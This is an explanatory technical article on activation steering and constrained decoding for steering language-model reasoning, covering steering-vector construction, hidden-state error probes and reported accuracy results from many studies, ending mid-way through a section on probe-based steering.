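# Activation steering and constrained decoding for keeping language-model reasoning off wrong paths

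## What are activation steering and constrained decoding, and at what point in generation do they act?

Activation steering and constrained decoding change what a language model writes as it writes, without retraining it. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Activation steering alters the numbers the model computes to produce each token. Constrained decoding leaves those numbers alone and limits which tokens may come next. Much of the early work on both methods dealt with topic, tone and output format. Researchers now also apply them to the reasoning trace, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. They hope to stop a bad step before it enters the trace, because every later step builds on the ones before it.

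### How a transformer produces one token

Most current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the transformer as a long series of additions, which makes it fairly easy to see where an intervention can act.

The model first represents each token of the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it, and the running vector is called the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token position is an activation, or hidden state. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for instance, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at every token position.

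A layer makes two additions. Its attention heads assign a weight to each position up to the current one, collect information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and add the result to the stream. A feed-forward network then works on the current position alone and adds its own output:

activation after the layer = activation before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

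Layers pass information to one another only through the residual stream (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so a change to the stream at one layer carries through to later layers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation at the final position by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, and gets one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

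P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A decoding procedure then picks the next token by taking the most likely one (greedy decoding) or drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

The new token is added to the text, and the whole computation runs again on the longer input. Nothing in this loop marks a token as doubtful. If the sampler draws "54" as the product of 7 and 8, later steps process the 54 in the same way as the numbers in the question. The model may later write that it made a mistake, but the 54 stays in its input.

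That measurably lowers accuracy. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and then had them solve the problem afresh. Accuracy typically fell by 10–20 points compared with a clean start, though the drop varied widely. On a hard subset of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, OpenAI's small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% when shown one wrong draft, while GPT-5 barely changed (88.8% to 88.1%). Labelling the draft as wrong did not remove the effect. Because the drafts were complete attempts placed in the prompt, the experiment only approximates an error in the middle of a reasoning trace. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) comes closer by planting errors in a model's own earlier turns. Accuracy on later turns fell as the share of planted errors rose. Among models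 without a separate thinking phase, larger ones were no less prone to this.

### What counts as a wrong path

Reasoning can go wrong without containing anything false. In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) built logic puzzles with known proofs so that they could grade every step. In one puzzle, the model must show that Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous, given that cats are carnivores, that no carnivore is herbivorous and that carnivores are mammals. Writing "every carnivore is a cat" would be an invalid inference. Saparov and He call a step like "Fae is a mammal" "misleading" because it is valid but doesn't help complete the proof. The GPT-3 models they tested were good at single deductions but tended to go wrong when several valid steps were available.

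Miscalculation is the other obvious case. In its instructions for finding errors, *InT* (2026) lists false sums such as 2 + 3 = 6 alongside logical fallacies, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. (With 5 > 4 and 10 > 1, that would make −5 greater than 3.) The instructions count an error as critical only if the trace does not recover from it later. A wrong path, then, is a stretch of reasoning that begins with a false calculation, an invalid inference or a valid step that leads nowhere, and from which the trace never recovers.

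Where a wrong path begins depends on the method used to find it. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first invalid step. They used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to judge each segment of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces on competition mathematics. Over 85% of the failures began in the first 30% of the trace. The reasoning after that point was usually coherent from line to line but wrong as a whole, and 43.5% of the traces contained just one invalid segment.

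Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied when a reasoning trace becomes unrecoverable. They cut wrong traces at many points, sampled new continuations from each cut, and looked for the first step from which the success rate stayed at or below 10% for the rest of the trace. In their example, a trace sets up a sound approach, makes a sign error, and then works out the consequences of that error. The sign error is the step they want to find. Among traces that had such a step, it came at a median of 70% of the way through for a 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

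The two sets of figures come from different models and problems, so they do not strictly conflict. The different definitions alone could also explain the gap, since a model can write something false early and still have a fair chance of correcting it many lines later.

### A failed attempt does not always mean missing knowledge

Steering and constrained decoding shift probability among tokens that the model could already generate, without teaching it anything. They can therefore help only when the model could have produced a correct solution without them.

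Language models can often solve a problem they failed on the first attempt if they are given more tries. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*. Qwen3-4B averaged 32.6% on AIME 2024 but solved 63.3% of the problems at least once in 32 tries. The share of problems solved at least once in k tries is usually called pass@k, and *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) treats it as an estimate of what a model can potentially solve.

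Lucky guesses do not fully account for such numbers. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark whose answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, which are too hard to guess by chance. GPT-5 solved 29% of its problems in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). But going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5 percentage points, and when Epoch's researcher gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, it solved none.

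Restarting generation from inside a failed trace gives more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues resumed from the last valid segment before the error, and in more than 20% of failed traces at least one new continuation reached the right answer. Jeon and colleagues cut failed traces at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the traces they show, the success rate was high at the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. In these cases the model could have reached the right answer but took a wrong path. Such cases were a minority in the data of Subhnil and colleagues, where fewer than half of the wrong traces were recoverable at any point, including the start. "Unrecoverable" here means that 8 or 16 samples almost never succeeded, so it remains unknown whether an intervention other than resampling would have worked.

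Repeated sampling can produce a right answer without showing which sample it is. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem on MATH, a set of mathematics word problems, the share that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy when choosing one answer by majority vote or with a learned scoring model rose from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. Bay and Yearick (2026) conclude in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer rather than generating one. Steering and constrained decoding have the same problem at each step, because neither can favour a good next step until something distinguishes it from a bad one.

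### Where the two interventions act

Steering acts before the model computes the logits. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which the experimenter takes a direction in activation space, multiplies it by a chosen strength, and adds it to the residual stream at the input of one layer. The paper's simplest direction is the difference between the activations for "Love" and for "Hate". All the remaining layers then work on the altered activations. The change also affects later positions, because their attention heads use information from the altered ones.

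Steering affects any particular token indirectly. If the vector were added right after the last layer, then ignoring the rescaling that most models apply there, each token's logit would shift by the dot product of the vector and that token's column in the unembedding matrix. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, the remaining layers transform the change first, and no such formula holds. Either way, steering shifts the logits of the whole vocabulary, including those of tokens nobody meant to change.

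A constraint acts after the model has computed the logits and before the sampler picks a token. A hard constraint sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives them probability zero and divides the total among the remaining tokens. A soft constraint adds or subtracts a fixed amount instead. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) control reading level, politeness and toxicity this way, adding a bonus to the logits of words typical of the style they want. The constraint doesn't change the activations that produced the current logits, so it affects the next step only through the token that was picked.

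To illustrate the difference, suppose a model has just written "7 × 8 =" and the next token can only be the correct "56", with logit 2.0, or the incorrect "54", with logit 2.3.

| Intervention | Logit of "56" | Logit of "54" | Probability of "56" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| Steering that adds 0.5 to the right logit | 2.5 | 2.3 | 0.55 |
| Steering that adds 0.5 to the wrong logit | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.31 |
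| Mask on the wrong token | 2.0 | −∞ | 1.00 |

Without steering, greedy decoding writes "54" every time and sampling writes it more than half the time. Adding 0.5 to the right token's logit makes greedy decoding get the step right, but sampling still fails 45% of the time. Over a long trace with ten independent forks like this one, the same shift raises the chance of sampling the right token at all ten from about 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 400. This assumes that the vector favours the right token at every fork. The third row shows a fork where it favours the wrong one.

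The mask makes it impossible for the model to generate "54", provided that some rule can be used to identify it as wrong, and here a calculator is enough. In the puzzle about Fae, a proof checker could block "every carnivore is a cat", but not "Fae is a mammal", because that statement is true and follows from the premises. If the rule mistakenly rejects the correct token, the mask makes that token impossible to generate too.

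### What each method needs

Steering needs access to the model's activations at every step of generation, which in practice means running the model or having the cooperation of whoever does. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a partial workaround, which searches for text that, when added to the prompt, produces the same activations as steering would. This worked almost perfectly for making a model answer in German. It worked less well for making a model stop refusing requests, and only partially on the stricter of two tests.

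Steering also needs examples from which to derive the direction. Turner and colleagues needed only one pair of prompts to steer sentiment. For reasoning, the natural examples are good and bad traces, but the vector can also encode other differences between the two groups, such as length or difficulty. Someone must then choose the layer and the strength.

The idea of activation steering is somewhat older than the name. In 2020, the Plug and Play Language Model used a classifier to push activations towards a desired attribute, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors by numerical optimisation. In 2023, Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which gets a usable vector simply by subtraction.

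Constrained decoding goes back further, at least to 2006 work by Tromble and Eisner. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) turned it into a general tool. The user writes a formal grammar for the output. At each step, a parser takes the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows, and the decoder discards the rest. This requires control of the next-token probabilities, which commercial services such as OpenAI's did not offer at the time. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model to work well under a given grammar, which improved constrained output by 9.8 points on average across three tasks.

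For reasoning, the harder requirement of constrained decoding is the rule to enforce. A grammar can describe a well-formed list of facts or a parse tree, but not a sound argument in ordinary language. Arithmetic is about the easiest part of reasoning to check mechanically, but even arithmetic checks have a modest yield. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found a false equation in only 32.9% of the wrong traces from one fairly weak model, whose average accuracy was 27.8%. Even a perfect calculator built into the decoder would have had no false equation to block in the other two-thirds.

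## How is a steering vector built, and what does adding it do to reasoning?

Researchers usually build a steering vector for reasoning by comparing a model's activations on correct and incorrect attempts. They hope that adding the vector will push the model towards the states in which it tends to be right, but how they build the vector determines how much else it encodes.

### Collecting correct and incorrect traces

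The researcher first has the model attempt each of a few hundred problems several times, sampling at random so that the attempts differ, and then grades the final answers. If the model gets 3 of 8 attempts right, the problem supplies 3 correct traces and 5 incorrect ones. If it gets all 8 right or all 8 wrong, the researcher discards the problem because there are no correct and incorrect traces to compare.

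Labelling a whole reasoning trace by its final answer is crude, because a trace that ends in a wrong answer can contain many good steps. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) labels individual steps instead. The researchers ran Qwen3 models on 200 mathematics problems, stopped wherever the next token was especially uncertain, and sampled 32 possible next steps from that point. GPT-5.6 then judged which steps made progress. Two PhD annotators checked 200 of its labels, and both accepted 86.5% of them.

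Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, took their bad examples from the model's real mistakes or, alternatively, from strings of 75 random characters. They had also tried asking the model for a wrong answer, but dropped the idea because giving a wrong answer on request might count as good reasoning. The random strings worked better than no contrast at all, but a vector built from them could encode anything that distinguishes a reasoning problem from gibberish.

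### Why both attempts should be at the same problem

A simple model shows what goes wrong without pairing. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part q that depends on the problem (its topic, wording and difficulty), a shift c that is present only when the reasoning is correct, and some noise. The model solves an easy problem A in 9 of 10 attempts and a hard problem B in 1 of 10. If the researcher pools all 20 traces, the correct group is nine parts A to one part B, and the incorrect group is the reverse. Ignoring the noise, the difference between the two group averages is

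(0.9 q(A) + 0.1 q(B) + c) − (0.1 q(A) + 0.9 q(B)) = c + 0.8 (q(A) − q(B))

The last term points from the hard problem to the easy one, regardless of whether the reasoning is correct. If A is arithmetic and B is geometry, it also points from geometry to arithmetic. Adding it would push the model towards the state it is in when it reads an easy arithmetic problem, which doesn't make a geometry problem easier. Subtracting within each problem first cancels q(A) and q(B), leaving only c.

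Pairing cannot remove differences between attempts at the same problem, so if the wrong attempts tend to be longer, the vector will partly encode length. Noise also remains, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of problems, according to a theorem in *Learning to Ponder* (2025). *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a cleaning step for a vector built from 100 problems. This step finds directions that carry problem content and subtracts the vector's component along them. For a single unit-length content direction u, the cleaned vector is v − (v · u)u.

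### Four ways to compute the direction

Write h⁺(i) and h⁻(i) for the activations on a correct and an incorrect attempt at problem i, recorded at the same layer. The most common recipe averages the paired differences over all N problems. Its usual names are difference of means and contrastive activation addition:

v = (1/N) Σ [h⁺(i) − h⁻(i)]

A second recipe trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether the reasoning is correct. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise the prediction error over all recorded activations h(j), where the label y(j) is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The weights then serve as the steering vector:

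v = w, where w and b minimise Σ loss(y(j), w · h(j) + b)

The third uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most:

v = first principal component of the set {h⁺(i) − h⁻(i)}

This recipe can go wrong in two ways. First, a principal component has no built-in sign, so v and −v are equally valid, and the researcher must test which one helps. Second, standard software subtracts the average from the data before finding the component, which removes the shared difference the researcher wants. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, only zeros would be left.

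The fourth recipe trains the vector itself by gradient descent. It freezes the model, adds v to the activations, measures how badly the model then does, and adjusts v to reduce the error:

v = the vector that minimises Σ loss(model's output with h + v, correct answer)

Only this last recipe tests the effect of adding the vector while building it. The other three describe activations that the model produced without steering. The recipes may also find different directions. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) built probe, mean-difference and optimised vectors for one small model they had trained on number puzzles. In the residual stream, vectors from different recipes overlapped little more than random directions would, and none consistently improved the model's answers.

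### Choosing positions, layer and strength

The researcher must also choose which tokens to record activations from. Højer and colleagues used the last token of each example, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over every token in a step. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes recording at a fixed distance before the end of a sentence, for a vector meant to capture when a model is about to change course. Recording before a step helps capture the state that led to its words, without the influence of the words themselves.

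Most researchers steer at a layer in the middle of the model or somewhat later. *Learning to Ponder* reports the best results for layers 16–24 of 32, and *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* uses layer 20 of 28. Zhang and colleagues trained probes at ten depths and chose the layer where good and bad steps were easiest to tell apart. That layer was 60–80% of the way through, depending on the model, and their steering also worked best at those depths. They suggest that very late layers do worse because too few layers remain to use the change.

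Steering with strength α changes an activation h to h + αv, so the size of the change depends on both α and the length of v. *Learning to Ponder* scales every vector to length 1, whereas Højer and colleagues scale theirs to the typical length of the model's activations. Strengths of −2.6 in one paper and −100 in another therefore can't be compared without knowing the lengths of the vectors. Steering too strongly makes the output incoherent, so researchers try several strengths and keep the best.

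The search for steering settings needs its own problems, separate from those used to build the vector and those kept for the final test. If a researcher compares settings on only 60 problems and accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of each accuracy estimate is about 6 percentage points. Among dozens of combinations, one will probably look good by luck, and the researcher can detect this only by testing it on the final test problems.

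### A worked example in two dimensions

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show the main weakness of fixed steering, which adds the same vector at every generated token. Say the average activation is (1, 2) when the reasoning is correct and (3, 1) when it is incorrect. The difference of means is

v = (1, 2) − (3, 1) = (−2, 1)

At strength 0.5, steering adds (−1, 0.5) to every activation.

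| State | Before steering | After steering | Distance from (1, 2) before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting towards an error | (2.5, 1.2) | (1.5, 1.7) | 1.70 | 0.58 |
| Sound | (1.1, 2.1) | (0.1, 2.6) | 0.14 | 1.08 |

Steering moves the drifting state most of the way to the correct average. The sound state was almost there already, so it overshoots and ends up farther from the correct average than the drifting state does. The dot product with v is −5 for the average incorrect state, 0 for the average correct state and 2.4 for the sound state after steering. A probe that used v as its weights would therefore score the steered sound state as more correct than the average correct state, although the model may never have been in such a state before. Whether the overshoot does harm depends on how the later layers respond to it.

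A probe trained on these states could point in a different direction. Suppose that within both groups the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variance 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The best linear probe divides each coordinate of the difference (−2, 1) by its variance, which gives (−0.5, 4), a direction 56 degrees away. The second coordinate gets more weight because it is the more reliable sign of an error, even though the two groups differ more in the first.

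Fixed steering pushes the model's states whether or not its reasoning is on track, so the net effect depends on how often the model was already right. Suppose steering corrects 20% of the traces that would have failed and ruins 10% of those that would have succeeded. If accuracy without steering is p, the change is 0.2(1 − p) − 0.1p. Accuracy rises by 8 percentage points for a model that starts at 40%, but falls by 7 for one that starts at 90%. The obvious remedy is to steer only when the reasoning has gone wrong, which requires a way to detect errors.

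### What vectors read from activations have done to accuracy

Højer and colleagues added principal-component vectors at the middle layer of three models. They used strengths from −1 to 1 for Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, and from −3 to 3 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They tested the Pythia models on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to", where the correct next word is "Mary". They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on short deduction puzzles and on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. On each of the three tasks, at least one strength raised accuracy. They show these gains in plots but not in tables, and describe the gains for Pythia as slight.

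Only the GSM8K result concerns reasoning traces, since Højer and colleagues compared the logits of possible answers on the other two tasks. One problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. Without steering, Mistral treated "half that much" as half a bolt and answered 2.5. With steering, it wrote that half of 2 is 1 and answered 3, which is how steering is supposed to repair a faulty step. At a strength of 3, however, Mistral failed a problem about software downloads that it had previously solved, because it calculated 30% off 180 as 120.

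The robe answer came at a strength of −2.6, so the helpful direction was the opposite of the computed one, perhaps because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. Accuracy also jumped up and down between neighbouring strengths, so part of the gain at the best strength may be luck. A vector from the deduction puzzles raised GSM8K accuracy by almost as much as GSM8K's own vector. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures something general about solving reasoning tasks, but it could equally capture something as general as paying attention to the question.

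Other tests of vectors read from activations also found gains that were modest or did not transfer well. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) improved the mathematics scores of Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by adding a difference of mean activations. The vector mainly made the models use words that tend to accompany reasoning, and the steered models scored well below what eight worked examples in the prompt achieved. *Run-time Steering Can Surpass Post-Training*, a small 2025 replication project, subtracted activations on memory questions from activations on reasoning questions. Adding the result brought Llama-3.2-1B close to the 23% that a model specialised in reasoning scored on the same test. The project had not yet tested random vectors, so the gain may depend little on that particular direction.

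Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, found that a vector's gains on the kind of problem used to build it did not consistently carry over to other kinds. Results may not carry over between models either. Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that a fixed probe direction for cognitive biases such as the conjunction fallacy controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not work cleanly in a sibling model trained to reason on a stronger model's output.

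### Trained vectors do much better

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained their vectors by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. They trained only one vector at the end of each layer and kept all the original weights frozen. For comparison, they also ran the same kind of training with every weight free to change. The table shows percentage accuracy for models trained and tested on the same dataset (MATH is harder than GSM8K).

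| Model | Dataset | Before training | Trained vectors | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
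| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The vectors matched or beat full training in 6 of 16 comparisons, including runs that trained on one dataset and tested on the other, and fell 1 to 7 points short in the rest. They increase the parameter count of an 8-billion-parameter model by about 0.0016%.

Some of these gains overstate the improvement in reasoning. The checker gave credit only for a correct answer inside a special box, so a model that went from 0.6% to 74% was probably putting its answers in the wrong form before training. The gains for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 66.0% and 32.5%, are a better measure of how much reasoning improved.

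A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), examined what such vectors learn. Vectors at every layer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 14.3% to 42.9%, compared with 43.8% for full training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 11.7% to 25.8%, compared with 26.4% for full training. These scores come from random sampling. Llama scored 21.5% with greedy decoding and no vector, so changing the decoding method alone gave more than two-thirds of its gain.

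The follow-up also trained vectors at one layer at a time. In Qwen, the vector at the last layer mostly made the model begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the prompt without steering recovered about three-quarters of that vector's gain. The vector one layer earlier made the model favour words such as "calculations" over "solution", along with line breaks and the markers that open a code comment. These changes make the model set out its work differently, which can prevent errors even if the vector doesn't represent errors. Vectors at middle layers brought larger gains, with a single layer reaching up to about 40% accuracy, but how they work is still unclear.

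### Why a trained vector is closer to light fine-tuning

Once built, a trained vector and one read from activations work the same way. Adding either at the end of a layer is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, a constant that neural networks normally learn along with their other weights. When a researcher reads a vector from activations, the data determine its direction, and only the layer and strength remain to adjust. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reinforcement learning adjusts 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, about 131,000 values, according to whether the answers improve. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues used 8,790 training problems for GSM8K and 12,000 for MATH, all with answers that a program could check, while a difference of means needs only a few hundred problems.

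The training rule has its own version of pairing. Each attempt y at a problem x receives a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the method subtracts the average reward for that problem:

a(x, y) = r(x, y) − average reward over all attempts at x

The vectors then move in the direction that raises the probability of attempts with a positive a and lowers that of the others:

change in v ∝ average of a(x, y) × ∇ log P(y | x)

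If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 succeed, each counts zero and the problem has no effect on training, just as it would drop out of a paired comparison. Subtracting the average keeps easy problems from dominating, as pairing does for a difference of means. But reinforcement learning rewards anything that leads to more correct answers, including a better opening word or putting the answer in the required box. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model has an internal direction for correct reasoning, though it does support the view that the model already had most of the ability it needed, since such a small change was enough to bring it out.

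The trained vectors sometimes also work in closely related models. Vectors trained for Qwen2.5-1.5B improved Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct 94% as much as that model's own vectors did, but vectors trained for Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

Even a trained vector is the same for every token. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues also tried LoRA, a form of light fine-tuning that adds small matrices to the model's weights, so its effect depends on the current activation. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 85.4% with LoRA, 79.9% with the vectors and 86.5% with full training. LoRA also trains more parameters, which may explain part of its lead over the vectors. On the same dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly better with the vectors (87.2%) than with LoRA (85.4%).

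## Do hidden states reveal an error before it is written, and does pushing against that signal prevent it?

Probes can often predict better than chance whether a reasoning trace will end in a wrong answer, sometimes within the first few dozen tokens. Several researchers have tried to prevent the wrong answer by pushing the activations against the direction the probe reads. In nearly all of their tests, accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

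### Reading the outcome from the first step

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for signs of error in the hidden states of nine models. Each model attempted 100 problems from MATH, and the researchers trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of each trace to predict whether the final answer was wrong. They scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

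The first AUROC column in the table comes from cross-validation, in which the researchers trained the probe on four-fifths of the problems and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this so that each fifth was held out once. The second column comes from 200 new problems and covers the five models with a reported score.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, new problems |
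|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | – |

The paper's headline figure of 0.95 is for Qwen2.5-3B. The probe did much worse on the 7B and 14B Qwen models. The high scores for the largest models are hard to interpret, because Qwen2.5-72B solved only about half as many problems as the 7B model. One possible reason is that the researchers capped traces at 512 or 1,024 new tokens, depending on the experiment. If the 72B model often reached the cap before giving an answer, a probe on the last token could recognise a cut-off trace without detecting any mistake in it.

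For preventing errors, the start of the trace matters more. On Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the activation from the first reasoning step predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the same step's text. Right and wrong traces did not differ significantly in length or in how many numbers they contained. The model's ratings of its own confidence, out of 5, averaged 4.87 for right traces and 4.55 for wrong ones.

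In one of their examples, the problem is to find how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. The model correctly got 260 litres a day, then multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, but the probe gave the finished trace an error score of 0.93.

The first-step result comes from 89 traces, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.84. For the DeepSeek model, the first-step AUROC was 0.686. The researchers graded only final answers, so some first steps may already have contained the error.

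Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, found a similar signal in models trained to reason at length, which often reach several candidate answers within one trace. A probe on the last layer predicted whether each candidate was correct, with an AUROC above 0.7 in nearly every case and above 0.9 in the best one. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe could predict correctness before the candidate appeared. Its accuracy was 79% at the end of the passage leading up to a candidate and 14 points lower a tenth of the way through that passage.

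They used the probe to end the reasoning once it predicted with high confidence that a candidate answer was correct, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. They did not use it to steer, which requires not only a reliable probe but also that changing the activation along the probe's direction improve the answer. Even the early-stopping result may not extend to very long traces. The limit was 10,000 tokens per problem, and when Nwadike and colleagues reproduced the setup on the AIME 2025 competition with a 7B model, 56.7% of the traces exceeded it.

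### Is the probe reading the reasoning or the problem?

A probe could predict failure just by recognising hard problems. To test for this, Yuan and colleagues had four models attempt 50 problems five times each, and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For each model, only 13 to 24 of the problems had both kinds of attempt.

Wrong attempts got higher error scores on average. The gap, measured in standard deviations, was 0.55 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83, which does not match its table.) If the scores are normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65, 0.67, 0.54 and 0.69, so much of the 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B seems to reflect which problem the model was solving. For the DeepSeek model, which had 14 usable problems, wrong attempts scored slightly lower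 than right ones, but the difference was not significant.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations more carefully. Ouro-RLTT, the model tested, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. Kirin gave it logic puzzles and probed its activations over the first 48 tokens of each trace, using only traces that had not yet stated an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens, a common measure of confidence.

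On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, all among the harder ones, the probe scored 0.683. Those token probabilities combined with simple facts about the puzzle, such as prompt length and proof depth, scored 0.681. So difficulty can account for much of what the probe predicts, but not all of it. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe gave the right one the better score in 74% of 73 pairs.

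This remaining signal was mostly visible in the text too. Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, to read the same 48 tokens, and it picked the right attempt in 72% of the pairs. It also matched the probe on the first set of puzzles, with an AUROC of 0.770. A word-frequency classifier like the one Yuan and colleagues used scored only 0.641 on those puzzles. The gap of 0.20 that Yuan and colleagues found between activations and text might therefore shrink a good deal with a better text classifier.

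The probe may have been detecting that the model was about to answer early, rather than detecting errors as such. Across a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong attempt usually settled on an answer sooner than the right one. The probe chose correctly in 76% of the pairs where this happened and in 52% of the rest.

Token limits also distorted Kirin's labels. On one set of GSM8K problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct when the limit was 224 new tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. A probe trained on the first set of labels would partly have learned to predict which solutions were long.

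### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried to turn their probe into better answers from Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They began with steering. Writing ŵ for the probe's weights scaled to length 1, they changed each activation h to

h′ = h − α (h · ŵ) ŵ

At α = 1, this removes the activation's component along the error direction. At α = 8, it reverses that component and makes it seven times as large. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

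| α | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 53 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 60 |
| 1 | 55 | 61 |
| 2 | 55 | 62 |
| 5 | 56 | 60 |
| 8 | 47 | 64 |

The largest gain was 4 points, for the 7B model, at the same strength that lowered the 3B model's score by 6 points. Even if each score came from 200 problems, its standard error would be about 3.5 points, so the gains could easily be due to chance.

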